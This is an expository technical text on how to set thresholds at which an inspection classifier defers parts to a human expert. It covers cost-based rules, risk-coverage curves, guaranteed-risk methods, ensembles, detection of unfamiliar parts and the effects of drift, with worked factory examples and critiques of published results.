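The study proposes using high epistemic uncertainty to identify unfamiliar defects and refer them to a person. Its classification tests contained only defect types the classifiers were trained on, so they do not show whether the Bayesian score would rise above zero for a new type.

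## Setting the threshold at which a human is called

After a score ranks parts by uncertainty, engineers still have to decide how many the expert should see. In the running example, the number was fixed at 500 a day with no reason given. If engineers can put a price on mistakes and on the expert's time, they can calculate the threshold. Otherwise, they can set a limit on errors or reviews and find the threshold from labelled data.

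### Chow's rule

Suppose every wrong decision costs the same amount, every review has a fixed cost, and the expert is always right. If a prediction has probability r of being wrong, acting on it costs r times the cost of an error on average. Sending the part to the expert costs the same whether the prediction was right or wrong. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

r > cost of a review / cost of an error

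The decision on one part does not affect the cost of any other, so choosing the cheaper option for each part minimises the total cost. C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970. In an earlier paper on machines that read printed characters, Chow (1957) had already assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings.

If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the system should defer when its error probability is above 0.2. For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses this threshold as two cut-offs. The system labels a part "defective" if the defect probability is above 0.8, labels it "good" if the probability is below 0.2, and defers in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the model only needs to place each part on the correct side of the cut-offs. A two-class model that picks the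 more probable class never has an error probability above 0.5, so a review that costs more than half as much as an error is never worthwhile.

The rule changes if the expert makes mistakes, because a constant review cost does not account for the expert's quality (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023, *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*).

### When an escape costs more than a false reject

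On an inspection line, an escape and a false reject rarely cost the same. Suppose that in the running example an escape costs 500, a false reject 10 and a review 2, in the plant's currency. For a part with defect probability q, the average cost is 500q if the station passes it, 10(1 − q) if the station rejects it, and 2 if the expert reviews it.

Passing is cheaper than a review when 500q < 2, or q is below 0.4%. Rejecting is cheaper than a review when 10(1 − q) < 2, or q is above 80%. Between these values, the station should call the expert. Without an expert, the station would have to either pass or reject. These options cost the same when 500q = 10(1 − q), so the cut-off would be q = 10/510, or 1.96%.

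| Defect probability | Cost of passing | Cost of rejecting | Cost of review | Best choice | Best choice without an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 9.99 | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| 1% | 5.00 | 9.90 | 2 | Review | Pass |
| 10% | 50.00 | 9.00 | 2 | Review | Reject |
| 50% | 250.00 | 5.00 | 2 | Review | Reject |
| 90% | 450.00 | 1.00 | 2 | Reject | Reject |

At a defect probability of 1.96%, passing a part and rejecting it both cost about 9.80 on average. At any other probability, the cheaper of the two choices costs less than that, so a review that costs more than 9.80 is never worthwhile.

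Unequal costs also change which parts the expert should review. If uncertainty is measured as one minus the highest probability, the spring with a 0.97 probability of being good scores 0.03, and a part with a 0.85 probability of being defective scores 0.15, so the second part would go to the expert first. But the cheaper automatic decision has an expected cost of 9.70 for the spring and 1.50 for the other part, so the station should send the spring to the expert and reject the other part automatically. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a rule for any set of costs, which is to find the decision with the lowest expected cost and defer if that cost exceeds the cost of a review.

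The same prices make it possible to compare the arrangements from the running example, if the expert is always right:

| Arrangement | Escapes | False rejects | Reviews | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station acts on every prediction | 10 | 196 | 0 | 6,960 |
| Expert re-inspects every rejection | 10 | 0 | 386 | 5,772 |
| Expert gets the 500 most uncertain parts | 3 | 56 | 500 | 3,060 |
| Expert inspects every part | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

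Despite its lower selective risk, re-inspecting every rejection costs nearly twice as much as deferring the uncertain parts, because seven more defective parts escape.

A cut-off of 0.4% requires very low probabilities to be accurate, and these are the hardest to check. If 1,000 validation parts each have a stated defect probability of about 0.4%, roughly four should be defective. But even if exactly four are, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1%, and at 1% passing a part costs, on average, more than twice as much as reviewing it. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class.

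Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, sets the cut-offs by counting labelled examples instead of using the model's probabilities directly. His method takes examples that the model did not train on and counts how many defective and good parts score above each possible cut-off. It then picks the pass and reject cut-offs with the lowest total cost, given the cost of each outcome and the share of defective parts. The score therefore only has to rank the parts. In the running example, the reject cut-off belongs where a score is 196 times as common among defective parts as among good ones. That ratio is 49 times 4, because good parts outnumber defective ones by 49 to 1 and rejecting a part is worthwhile only once the odds of a defect reach 4 to 1.

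Tortorella tested the method on a diabetes data set of 768 patients with seven combinations of costs. A review band was useful for only three of the combinations. For the other four, deferring a case lost so much of the benefit of a correct answer that it was better to decide every case automatically.

### Limits on errors or reviews instead of costs

Many organisations can't say what an error costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of how hard it is to set a price on disengaging a car's autopilot. An engineer can instead set a limit on selective risk (the error rate on the cases the model decides itself) and maximise coverage (the share of cases it decides), or fix the coverage and minimise selective risk. A plant that inspects 10,000 parts a day and has enough staff to review 500 of them has in effect fixed its coverage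 at 95%.

Franc and colleagues proved that these two problems and Chow's cost problem have the same kind of solution. The system ranks cases by the expected cost of acting on them, decides those below a threshold and defers those above it. The problems differ only in how the threshold is found. If many cases fall exactly on the threshold, the system may have to decide a random share of them to meet the limit.

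A limit on selective risk limits the average error rate of the system's automatic decisions. With a limit of 1%, the system can automatically make a decision that has a 3% chance of being wrong, as long as enough safer decisions bring the average down. Engineers who want no automatic decision to have an error probability above 1% need to set the threshold at 1%, which means more human reviews.

A single limit on the reject rate can also allow one class to be sent to the human more often than the other. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore sets a separate limit for each class and looks for the best ranking of the remaining cases, without needing to know the error costs.

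### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the coverage and selective risk that each threshold would give. To draw it, engineers sort labelled cases from least to most uncertain, accept them one at a time, and plot the selective risk at each level of coverage. Some researchers present the same information by plotting accuracy on the cases the system keeps against the share it defers. They call this measure non-rejected accuracy, where "rejected" means that the case was deferred, not that the part was scrapped.

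The first two rows below come from the running example, and the other two are invented to continue it:

| Review rate | Parts the station decides | Errors among them | Selective risk | Non-rejected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 206 | 2.06% | 97.94% |
| 5% | 9,500 | 59 | 0.62% | 99.38% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 27 | 0.30% | 99.70% |
| 20% | 8,000 | 12 | 0.15% | 99.85% |

The first 500 reviews remove 147 errors, but the next 500 remove only 32 and cost 1,000. If all 32 errors are false rejects, removing them saves the plant 320, so it should stop at 5%. If two of them are escapes, removing them saves 1,300, and the plant should continue. The curve shows which case applies only if engineers draw it separately for escapes and false rejects.

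A curve can be compared with two reference lines. A useless score gives a flat line at the overall error rate. A perfect score defers every error before any correct prediction, so a system with error rate e and coverage c can't have a selective risk below (e − (1 − c)) / c, or zero if that is negative. The running example has an error rate of 2.06%, so perfect ranking would bring its selective risk to zero with 206 reviews.

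Researchers often compare confidence scores by the area under the risk-coverage curve, where smaller is better. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that this area gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If 10,000 parts are inspected and one of the ten most confident predictions is wrong, the selective risk at that point is 10%, even though the error affects only one part. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all cases instead of by the accepted ones. This substantially changed the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six data sets.

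A plant that has already chosen its review rate does not need the area under the risk-coverage curve, because it will use only one point on that curve. The area matters more to people developing new scores. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two models with the same accuracy, one is better at separating errors from correct predictions at every cut-off if and only if it has lower risk at every coverage. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how many reviews the plant can handle.

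### Thresholds with a guarantee

The simplest method is to choose the threshold that gives the highest coverage on labelled validation data while meeting the target for selective risk. This tends to underestimate the true risk. Suppose the station accepts 900 validation parts and gets four wrong. Its measured selective risk is 0.44%, but if the true risk were 1.0%, about one such test in twenty would still produce four errors or fewer. Trying many thresholds makes the problem worse, because the one that looks best may do so partly by luck.

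Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), replaces the measured risk with an upper limit. If the system accepts n labelled cases and gets k of them wrong, the limit b solves

Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, with j running from 0 to k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n, and δ is the accepted chance that the true risk is above the limit. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true risk is b. With no errors and δ = 5%, the limit is roughly 3/n, so ZF's zero misses among 88 defective springs are consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

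SGR sorts the labelled cases by confidence and starts with a threshold in the middle. If the limit there is below the target, it tries a threshold that accepts more cases; otherwise, it tries one that accepts fewer. It halves the search range each time, so 5,000 cases take 13 steps. To allow for these repeated attempts, SGR divides δ by the number of steps. The guarantee holds for any confidence score, calibrated or not, though a poor ranking leads to low coverage or a limit far from the target.

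Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, using a network with an accuracy of 93.54%. They used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to test it, with δ = 0.1%:

| Target risk | Limit from SGR | Risk on test images | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

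The risk on the test images stayed below the limit every time, but the published limits are tighter than those the formula gives for these settings. At the 1% target, the network misclassified about 31 of the roughly 3,900 images it accepted in the half used to set the threshold. For these counts, the formula gives a limit of about 1.5%, not the published 0.99%. A plant that applied the method to 5,000 labelled images can therefore expect lower coverage than the table shows for the same guarantee.

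*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which is about when to trust a computer's check of a mathematical answer, describes two other ways to allow for the search that would also work for inspection. Engineers can fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labels and divide δ among them. Or they can choose a threshold using one set of data and calculate its limit using another, which avoids dividing δ but requires more labelled cases.

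A limit on selective risk does not limit the number of reviews, so *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also gives guarantees for the share of cases accepted and the system's overall utility. A stricter threshold doesn't always lower selective risk, because it may remove more correct predictions than errors. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends conformal methods, which set limits from labelled examples, to cover this case.

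*On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (2026) still uses SGR to decide which images of diatoms (microscopic algae) should go to a taxonomist. SGR does not require well-calibrated confidence scores, because it counts errors directly, although the study states that the threshold is trustworthy only if the scores are well calibrated.

All these guarantees assume that future parts resemble the labelled ones. A threshold certified on ZF's older workpieces, for example, might have missed its target on the more recent ones, on which the originally installed model made more errors. Guarantees on escapes also require many defective parts. To show with 95% confidence that the station automatically passes fewer than 1% of defective parts, engineers would need to test 299 defective parts and find that it automatically passed none.

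### Learning a deferral rule from an ensemble

Engineers usually choose the uncertainty score first and the threshold afterwards. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing a fixed threshold on an ensemble's confidence with a policy learned from the ensemble's behaviour. The method runs three or five trained networks on labelled validation images and records the highest average probability and the entropy of the average probabilities for each image. A small additional network learns from these numbers to predict the probability that the ensemble is wrong, and the system defers an image if that probability is above a threshold.

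A threshold is still necessary, but it applies to a learned score. The team chooses it by minimising a weighted sum of penalties for missing a target accuracy, missing a target deferral rate and poor calibration. This does not guarantee that the targets are met. The team aimed for 99% accuracy and 5% deferral in its tests, but on one set of brain scans the five-network version reached 95.4% accuracy with a 7.4% deferral rate.

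Across twelve sets of medical images, the method reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 68.2% compared with a standard ensemble. Some of the individual comparisons used very few images. The percentages for one set of head scans are consistent with a test set of 30 images. If that is its size, the learned rule kept 28 images and the standard ensemble kept 25, and each got two wrong.

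It is also unclear why the method works. The entropy of the average prediction measures total uncertainty, so it does not separate disagreement from ambiguity, although the team describes it as a measure of disagreement. With only two classes, the entropy also adds no information beyond the highest probability. In that case, the additional network could improve the ranking only by treating some confident predictions as less reliable than doubtful ones.

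In inspection, the additional network would also have few errors to learn from. At the running example's error rate, 1,000 validation parts would produce only about 20 errors. The team warns that performance depends on the quality of the validation data and can suffer when conditions change.

### Thresholds for robots

A robot can use the same kind of rule to decide whether to act on its reading of a situation. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) tested when this helps in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*. Their classifier recognises a person's activity from a sequence of sensor data, and the robot switches to a safer behaviour when a prediction is too uncertain.

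They compared seven uncertainty scores. Four came from a single softmax output: entropy, margin, highest probability and the variation ratio, another measure based on the most likely class. Two came from 30 passes with Monte Carlo dropout, and one was the entropy of a three-member ensemble. To see how accurate a model must be before its scores are useful, they also trained the model on between 5% and 70% of the training data, three times at each size. They called a model competent if its more uncertain predictions were reliably more likely to be wrong and this relationship was similar in all three runs.

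| Data set | Classes | Test cases | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy at which scores began to rank errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGO4D (first-person recordings) | 7 | 1,875 | 63.5% | About 58% |
| iAssist (motion sensors and gaze in daily life) | 8 | 6,514 | 96.5% | About 70% |
| GTEA (activities recorded with gaze) | 20 | 1,954 | 46% | About 33% |

The team treats these levels as specific to each data set. The levels can't be transferred to inspection, where a station that passes every part is right 98% of the time but has no useful ranking.

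Once a model was competent, the choice of score made little difference. When the team matched the scores on EGO4D so that the robot acted equally often under each, the other scores agreed with softmax entropy on at least 97.8% of the decisions to act or defer. On a production line, scores that agree this often could still differ on many of the parts they defer. If two scores disagreed on 2.2% of 10,000 parts and each deferred 500, each would defer 110 parts that the other did not.

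Changing the threshold affected the error rate more than switching from entropy to margin, which changed it by less than half a percentage point. When the robot acted only on the most confident tenth of EGO4D predictions and deferred the rest, the error rate fell from 36.5% to 19.9%, but about one in five of its actions would still be wrong.

The team then simulated a robot that had to go left, right or straight ahead through a narrow passage. It assigned the seven EGO4D activities to the three movements by an arbitrary rule, and a wrong movement could cause a collision. Loosening the threshold so that the robot acted more often raised the collision rate from 7.2% to 35.2% and the average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. When the robot acted on about 40% of cases, the four scores compared gave nearly the same collision rates. A robot that drove straight ahead when uncertain had far more collisions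 than one that waited.

Gaus and colleagues assign penalties to the robot's errors and deferrals, then choose the threshold with the lowest total penalty on validation data, following Chow's cost model. At the best threshold, the robot accepted every prediction when the penalty for an error was half that for a deferral, but deferred many when it was 20 times that for a deferral.

The results come from recorded data and a simplified simulation, not from a physical robot. The cost model gives every deferral the same fixed cost and leaves out failures of the fallback. The team cautions that its findings may not hold when errors have unequal costs or build on one another. The study did not test a case like an inspection line where a missed defect costs 50 times as much as a false reject.

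One result does not fit with the others. The team removed half the frames from the EGO4D sequences and reports that deferral reduced the error rate from 38.8% to 11.5%, much lower than the 19.9% on undamaged data. But the two figures use different thresholds. The 19.9% covers only the most confident 10% of predictions, while the 11.5% comes from a threshold that the team says accepted 80% of the undamaged cases.

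An error rate of 11.5% is impossible at 80% coverage, because even if every deferred case were an error, the remaining rate would be (38.8 − 20) / 80, or 23.5%. The threshold of 0.476 is also hard to reconcile with 80% coverage, because the average uncertainty on undamaged data was 0.803. If 80% of the scores were below 0.476 and none could exceed 1, their average could be at most 0.58. The robot probably acted on far fewer cases than the study reports. Since the study does not report the coverage on the damaged data, the 11.5% is not evidence that deferral works better there.

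The scores also failed to detect unfamiliar activities. When the team left a random 20% of the classes out of training, the AUROC for telling unfamiliar activities from familiar ones was 35% on EGO4D, 42% on GTEA and 49% on iAssist, where guessing would give 50%. On EGO4D, the model's highest probability averaged 0.738 for unfamiliar activities and 0.663 for familiar ones, so a threshold on this score would send familiar activities to a person before unfamiliar ones. The team suggests that the model assigned the new activities to the nearest known class because they resembled it closely. When the team left out the rarest classes instead, the AUROC on EGO4D rose to 67%.

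## Parts and defects the model has never seen

A deferral threshold chosen on labelled parts works only while later parts resemble them. Plants introduce new products, and machines produce defects that no engineer has photographed. A person should judge these parts, because the model has learned nothing about them. But the system defers a part only if its uncertainty score is high, and a network can give an unfamiliar image a very low score.

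### Why an unfamiliar part gets a familiar label

Suppose a classifier trained only on hooks, plugs and hammers is shown a gear. Softmax has no "none of these" option, so it divides a total probability of one among the three classes. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) points out that the classifier has to do this even when no known class is a good match. Equal probabilities for the three classes would be best for deferral, but ordinary training does not encourage this because every training image belongs to a known class.

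A simplified example shows how the classifier can become very confident instead. Imagine that it separates hooks from plugs using a single feature, which follows a bell curve around 10 for hooks and 20 for plugs, with a standard deviation of 4 for both. If the two parts are equally common, a part with feature value v has this probability of being a plug:

p(plug) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.625 · (v − 15)))

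The classifier assigns a typical plug, with a value of 20, a 0.96 probability of being a plug. It assigns a gear with a value of 40 a probability above 0.999999, although the gear lies five standard deviations from the average plug. The classifier has learned only that parts above 15 are probably plugs, and the gear is further above 15 than any ordinary plug.

Real networks use many features, and an unfamiliar part can also have features close to those of a known class. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection* tested a classifier built on DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, on CUB, a benchmark of bird photographs. The classifier accepted 16.3% of all unknown birds as known species, and 44.2% of the unknown birds to which it had given a confidence of at least 0.9.

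### New conditions, new types and gradual drift

Several different changes can make an image unfamiliar, and they call for different responses:

| Change | Factory example | Does the model have a correct label to give? |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions | A new lamp makes a known spring look darker | Yes |
| New part | A gear reaches a station trained on hooks and plugs | No |
| New defect type | A new lubricant stains the springs | Yes, if the labels are "good" and "defective"; no, if the model must name the defect |
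| Gradual drift | Dust builds up on a lens, or a tool wears down over weeks | Usually, but the model may become less reliable |

If the lamp is at fault, engineers should fix it so that experts don't have to review thousands of dark images. If the part is new, an expert has to identify it, and engineers can then add it to the training data.

Zhou, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *From Method-Centric Optimisation to Failure-Oriented Robustness*, make a similar distinction for aircraft turbine blades, between failures caused by poor training data and those caused by blur, noise or bad lighting. Where training data was the main problem, adding altered copies of training images raised a detection score from 0.290 to 0.599. Blurred images instead need to be enhanced or restored before detection.

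New conditions alone can make a detector perform much worse. PatchCore, a popular detector that compares small patches of an image with stored patches from good parts, scores an AUROC of 99.1% on the older MVTec benchmark. It scores only 71.0% on a set of aero-engine blades with changes in background, lighting and viewpoint, according to *SPARC* (2026). The benchmarks also differ in products and defects, so the change in conditions does not explain the whole gap, but *SPARC* reports a substantial loss from viewpoint changes in comparisons within the blade set.

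*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the best methods tested on this benchmark averaged below 60% on AU-PRO, a measure of how well a detector finds the defective area. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that one of the tested methods, MSFlow, lost 51.1% on a stricter version of this measure when the test images mixed several lighting conditions.

A detector can also be robust on one measure but not on another. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, one lighting change lowered AUROC by 1.7 points for one variant of the detector and by 5.1 for the other. The first variant's score for locating the defect fell by 9.3 points, and the second's by 4.3.

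### An experiment with ten unseen parts

Thuy and Benoit tested whether uncertainty scores can identify new parts. They used SIP-17, a set of computer-generated images of industrial parts, and trained networks on 5,100 images of five parts from a truck cabin: an air gun, an electrical component, a hammer, a hook and a plug. The test set combined 1,500 new images of these parts with 3,000 images of ten parts the networks had never seen, including forks, gears and pins. Any answer on an unseen part would be wrong, so the right response was to defer it.

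The base model was LeNet-5, a small network with about 81,000 weights, and the images were greyscale and only 32 by 32 pixels. The comparison covered a single network, a deep ensemble and three ensembles that need fewer computing resources, with results averaged over five runs.

The batch ensemble stores one shared set of weights W and gives each member i two short lists of numbers, rᵢ and sᵢ. The member's own weights are

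Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies the two grids of numbers entry by entry. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, so eight separate networks need 80,000 for that layer. A batch ensemble of eight needs 11,600, because each member adds only 200. A snapshot ensemble trains one network and saves copies of it at different moments during training. A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) ensemble trains several small networks inside a single larger one.

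| Model | Members | Accuracy on known parts | Training time | Time per image | Memory | Most common uncertainty on unseen parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 97.7% | 1 | 1 | 1 | About 0 bits |
| Deep ensemble | 8 | 98.5% | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.95 bits |
| Batch ensemble | 8 | 98.7% | 1.85 | About 1.5 | About 1.1 | 1.0 bits |
| Snapshot ensemble | 8 | 97.2% | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.75 bits |
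| MIMO ensemble | 3 | 96.6% | 1.5 | About 1.15 | About 1 | 0.85 bits |

Resource use is given as a multiple of a single network's. With five classes, total entropy can reach 2.32 bits, so even the best ensembles typically showed less than half the maximum uncertainty on unseen parts. In the deep and batch ensembles, much of this uncertainty was epistemic, meaning that the members disagreed. In the snapshot and MIMO ensembles, it was mainly within each member's prediction.

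The team then deferred every image whose uncertainty was above a threshold and measured accuracy on the rest. Two-thirds of the test images showed unseen parts, so a network that deferred nothing would have been correct on about a third of them. At low thresholds, which keep only the most certain predictions, accuracy rose to about 45% for the single network and 65% for the deep ensemble. The batch ensemble did better than the deep ensemble at every threshold.

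At 65% accuracy, the deep ensemble still kept about 54 wrong answers for every 100 right ones, and the single network kept about 122. Almost all of these errors must have been on unseen parts, because the networks made few mistakes on known ones. The test set contained two images of unseen parts for each image of a known one, so an image of an unseen part was roughly a quarter as likely as one of a known part to pass the deep ensemble's threshold, and about 60% as likely to pass the single network's.

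Few plants would receive twice as many unseen parts as known ones. If one part in 100 were unseen and the relative rates stayed the same, a threshold that let the deep ensemble keep half of the known parts would also let it keep about 13% of the unseen ones. Overall accuracy would still look excellent, because unseen parts would make up only about 0.3% of the parts kept.

Reducing the deep or batch ensemble from eight members to four hardly changed accuracy on known parts, but at low thresholds it lowered accuracy on the mixed test set by 5 to 8 percentage points. Engineers who chose an ensemble's size by its ordinary test accuracy would miss this loss.

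### Later results on industrial images

The experiment used a small network and synthetic images, so larger networks might be expected to do better. Tests on real industrial data since then have not shown that the problem is solved. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoAnomalyNCD*, trained a much larger network, a vision transformer, to sort defects by type. They then tested three scores on images from outside the known classes: the highest probability, the largest logit and the energy score. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) defines energy as

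E(x) = −T · log Σ exp(zₖ / T)

where the zₖ are the logits and T is a temperature, which it sets to 1. Energy is meant to be lower for familiar inputs. Unlike softmax, it changes when all the logits rise or fall together. Logits of 8, 3 and 3 give the same top probability as logits of 1, −4 and −4, about 0.99, but their energies are −8.01 and −1.01.

The difference helped little in practice. On the MVTec benchmark, all three scores had an AUROC of about 45%, slightly worse than random guessing. On Real-IAD, a larger industrial set, they reached 52% to 53%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of images from known classes, the scores also accepted 68% to 76% of those from unknown classes. Random guessing would have accepted 95%, so this measure is more favourable than the AUROC, and the study describes the test too briefly to explain why. Gaus and colleagues had similarly poor results with activities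 that were missing from their robot classifier's training data.

Three-dimensional scans are also difficult. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) trained detectors on two or four types of defect and tested them on the rest. On scans of toy-sized airplanes, one of the object categories, the AUROC for distinguishing defective objects from good ones ranged from about 47% to 58%. The best method reached 88% for identifying defective points, so it could often rank defective points above normal ones within a scan but could not reliably identify defective objects.

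A detector can also miss defect types that were absent from the data used to set its threshold. In *The Threshold Paradox*, Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi (2026) left some defect types out of that data on MVTec, then tested the detector on all types. Leaving out contaminated bottles raised the number of misses from zero to five. Leaving out two related kinds of surface damage on tiles caused the detector to miss 28 of 30 defects; it had caught all 30 when the threshold data included them. The detector was the same in both tests and its scores could separate these defects from good tiles, so the misses came from a misplaced threshold.

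Benchmarks are becoming more demanding. *UniSpector* (2026) combines seven industrial data sets and tests detectors on new defect types, in familiar products and in products with different materials and imaging conditions. A 2026 competition described in *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection* (2026) tests how well systems inspect industrial boards under production conditions absent from training, and scores them partly on how reliably they screen whole images.

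### A separate detector before the classifier

Engineers can put a separate check before the classifier instead of relying on the classifier's own uncertainty. The simplest checks examine the image file. If every training image was 1,024 pixels wide and had an average brightness between 90 and 130, the station can stop when an image is the wrong size or has a brightness of 40. These checks need very little computation and catch a failed lamp or a changed camera setting, but an unfamiliar part, such as a gear, will still pass them under normal light.

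A feature-space detector measures how far an image lies from the training data. The features are the numbers that a network computes just before its final layer. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together:

d(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of √((h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c))

Here h is the list of features for image x, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes the variation within classes. In the earlier one-feature example, the gear has a distance of 5 and a typical plug has a distance of 0, so the detector would flag the gear even though the classifier was almost certain about it. *MahaVar* (2026) also uses the distances to the other classes, because a familiar image tends to be much closer to one class than to the rest, and this gap tends to be smaller for an unfamiliar image.

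Distance does not help if a new part has nearly the same features as a known one. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tested this with photographs of similar-looking statues. Telling these apart is comparable to telling apart variants of a component. A threshold set to accept 90% of known statues also accepted 38.3% of unknown ones with features from DINOv2, and 21.6% with features from its successor, DINOv3.

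Anomaly detectors that learn only from good parts do not depend on a list of defect types, so they flag known defects as well as new ones. In the running example, a perfect detector of this kind placed before the classifier would send all 200 defective parts to the expert every day. A plant that wants the expert to see only new types has to build the detector from all the known classes, including known defects.

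The threshold for such a detector can be set using only good parts. Cools and colleagues hold back a quarter of the good training images, estimate the distribution of their scores and place the threshold at the 97.5th percentile. Their detector, a modified version of Dinomaly, caught 98% of the defects on MVTec and classified 95% of all images correctly. With the same kind of threshold, the original Dinomaly caught every defect but flagged so many good parts that its accuracy was only 79%. PatchCore gave lower scores to the good images stored in its memory than to new good images, so a threshold based on the stored images also caused many false alarms.

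*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) gives the number of good images engineers need to guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate. With 95% confidence, a 1% limit requires 299 good images, just as certifying a 1% limit on escapes requires 299 defective parts. The threshold then has to be the highest score among those images. With 150 images, the lowest limit engineers can guarantee is 1.98%.

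Deng then tested three detectors on small defects in real products, using 150 good images and a false-alarm limit of 10%. False-alarm rates averaged between 4.8% and 6.8%. At those rates, the running example's 9,800 good parts would produce 470 to 670 unnecessary reviews a day, about as many as the expert's whole workload of 500. The detector with the highest AUROC, 97.4%, caught 70.7% of the small defects. Its catch rate ranged from 45.5% to 87.9% depending on which good images Deng used, while its AUROC hardly changed. The weakest combination of detector and camera technique caught 8.9%.

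An alarm doesn't prove that the detector responded to the defect. For the detector with the 97.4% AUROC, the area with the highest scores overlapped the defect in 68.7% of images. When Deng compared the same areas with defects from other images, the figure was 68.0%. The detector may therefore have been responding to a region where defects often occur.

Detectors that compare parts with good examples are also sensitive to changes in imaging conditions. *NFAD* (2026) explains that new lighting, backgrounds, viewpoints or cameras can make good parts look different from what the detector learned as normal, which causes false alarms. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, darkening or shrinking the images lowered the AUROC of every such detector, including CSAD and SALAD, by at least 9.7 points.

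The same study trained a classifier on good images and on artificial defects added to them with an image editor. Its AUROC fell only from 94.9% to 94.1% under the same changes. A version trained without brightness or zoom changes fell from 93.2% to 92.5%. The artificial defects were missing, extra or misplaced parts, so the result may not apply to scratches. The team altered the test images by computer, so it makes no claim about real changes in conditions.

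Other methods adapt the detector. *NFAD* removes the directions in feature space that vary with lighting or camera position. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small amount of data from the new conditions to adjust the comparison with stored good examples.

Thuy and Benoit prefer the ensemble's own uncertainty to a separate detector. They argue that a separate detector is usually simpler to operate but often worse at choosing what to defer, because it shares no information with the classifier. An ensemble also tends to classify more accurately than a single network. Their experiment did not include a separate detector, so it did not test which approach defers better. The two approaches also miss different cases. An ensemble misses a gear that all its members classify as a plug, while a detector trained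 on known classes would not be expected to flag a familiar part on the boundary between two classes.

A plant can use both the ensemble and the detector, and call the expert if either score is too high. If the ensemble sends 5% of parts for review and the detector flags 1%, the expert reviews at most 6%. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) notes that mistaking a known condition for an unknown one adds to operators' workload, while the opposite mistake can lead to a wrong decision.

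Sikar and colleagues propose a deferral rule that is also based on distance, but it uses softmax probabilities instead of features. For each class, they average the probabilities of correctly classified training images, then defer an image if its probabilities are too far from that average. They evaluated the rule on handwritten digits and small photographs. The rule cannot recognise an unfamiliar part whose probabilities look like those of a typical plug, because the probabilities no longer show how far the part's features are from those of other plugs.

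### What drift does to a fixed threshold

A sudden change in lighting often produces a visible jump in scores, but gradual drift is harder to see. If images get 0.2% darker every day, no day looks different from the one before, but after 100 days the images are 18% darker. Engineers therefore need to compare current images with a fixed reference set as well as with recent production.

A fixed threshold does not keep the review rate fixed. Suppose the uncertainty scores follow a bell curve and the threshold sends the top 5% to the expert, or 500 parts a day. If drift changes every score by the same amount, the number of reviews changes as follows:

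| Change in scores | Review rate | Reviews per day |
|---|---|---|
| Down by half a standard deviation | 1.6% | 160 |
| None | 5.0% | 500 |
| Up by half a standard deviation | 12.6% | 1,260 |
| Up by one standard deviation | 26.0% | 2,600 |

A rising review rate is at least a warning to staff, although the expert may not be able to handle the extra parts. A falling rate is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. Uncertainty scores can fall when images get worse, because the damage sometimes makes a network more confident without making it more accurate. A plant that always sends the 500 most uncertain parts for review keeps the workload steady, but the error rate on the remaining parts can then rise with no change in the number of reviews to warn staff.

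Without labels, engineers can monitor image brightness and sharpness, the distribution of features, the uncertainty scores and the share of parts the station rejects. Sikar and colleagues list statistical measures for comparing training data with new data, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. These measures can show that the images have changed, but not whether the model now makes more mistakes. For example, a new background might change the features a lot but barely affect the model's decisions.

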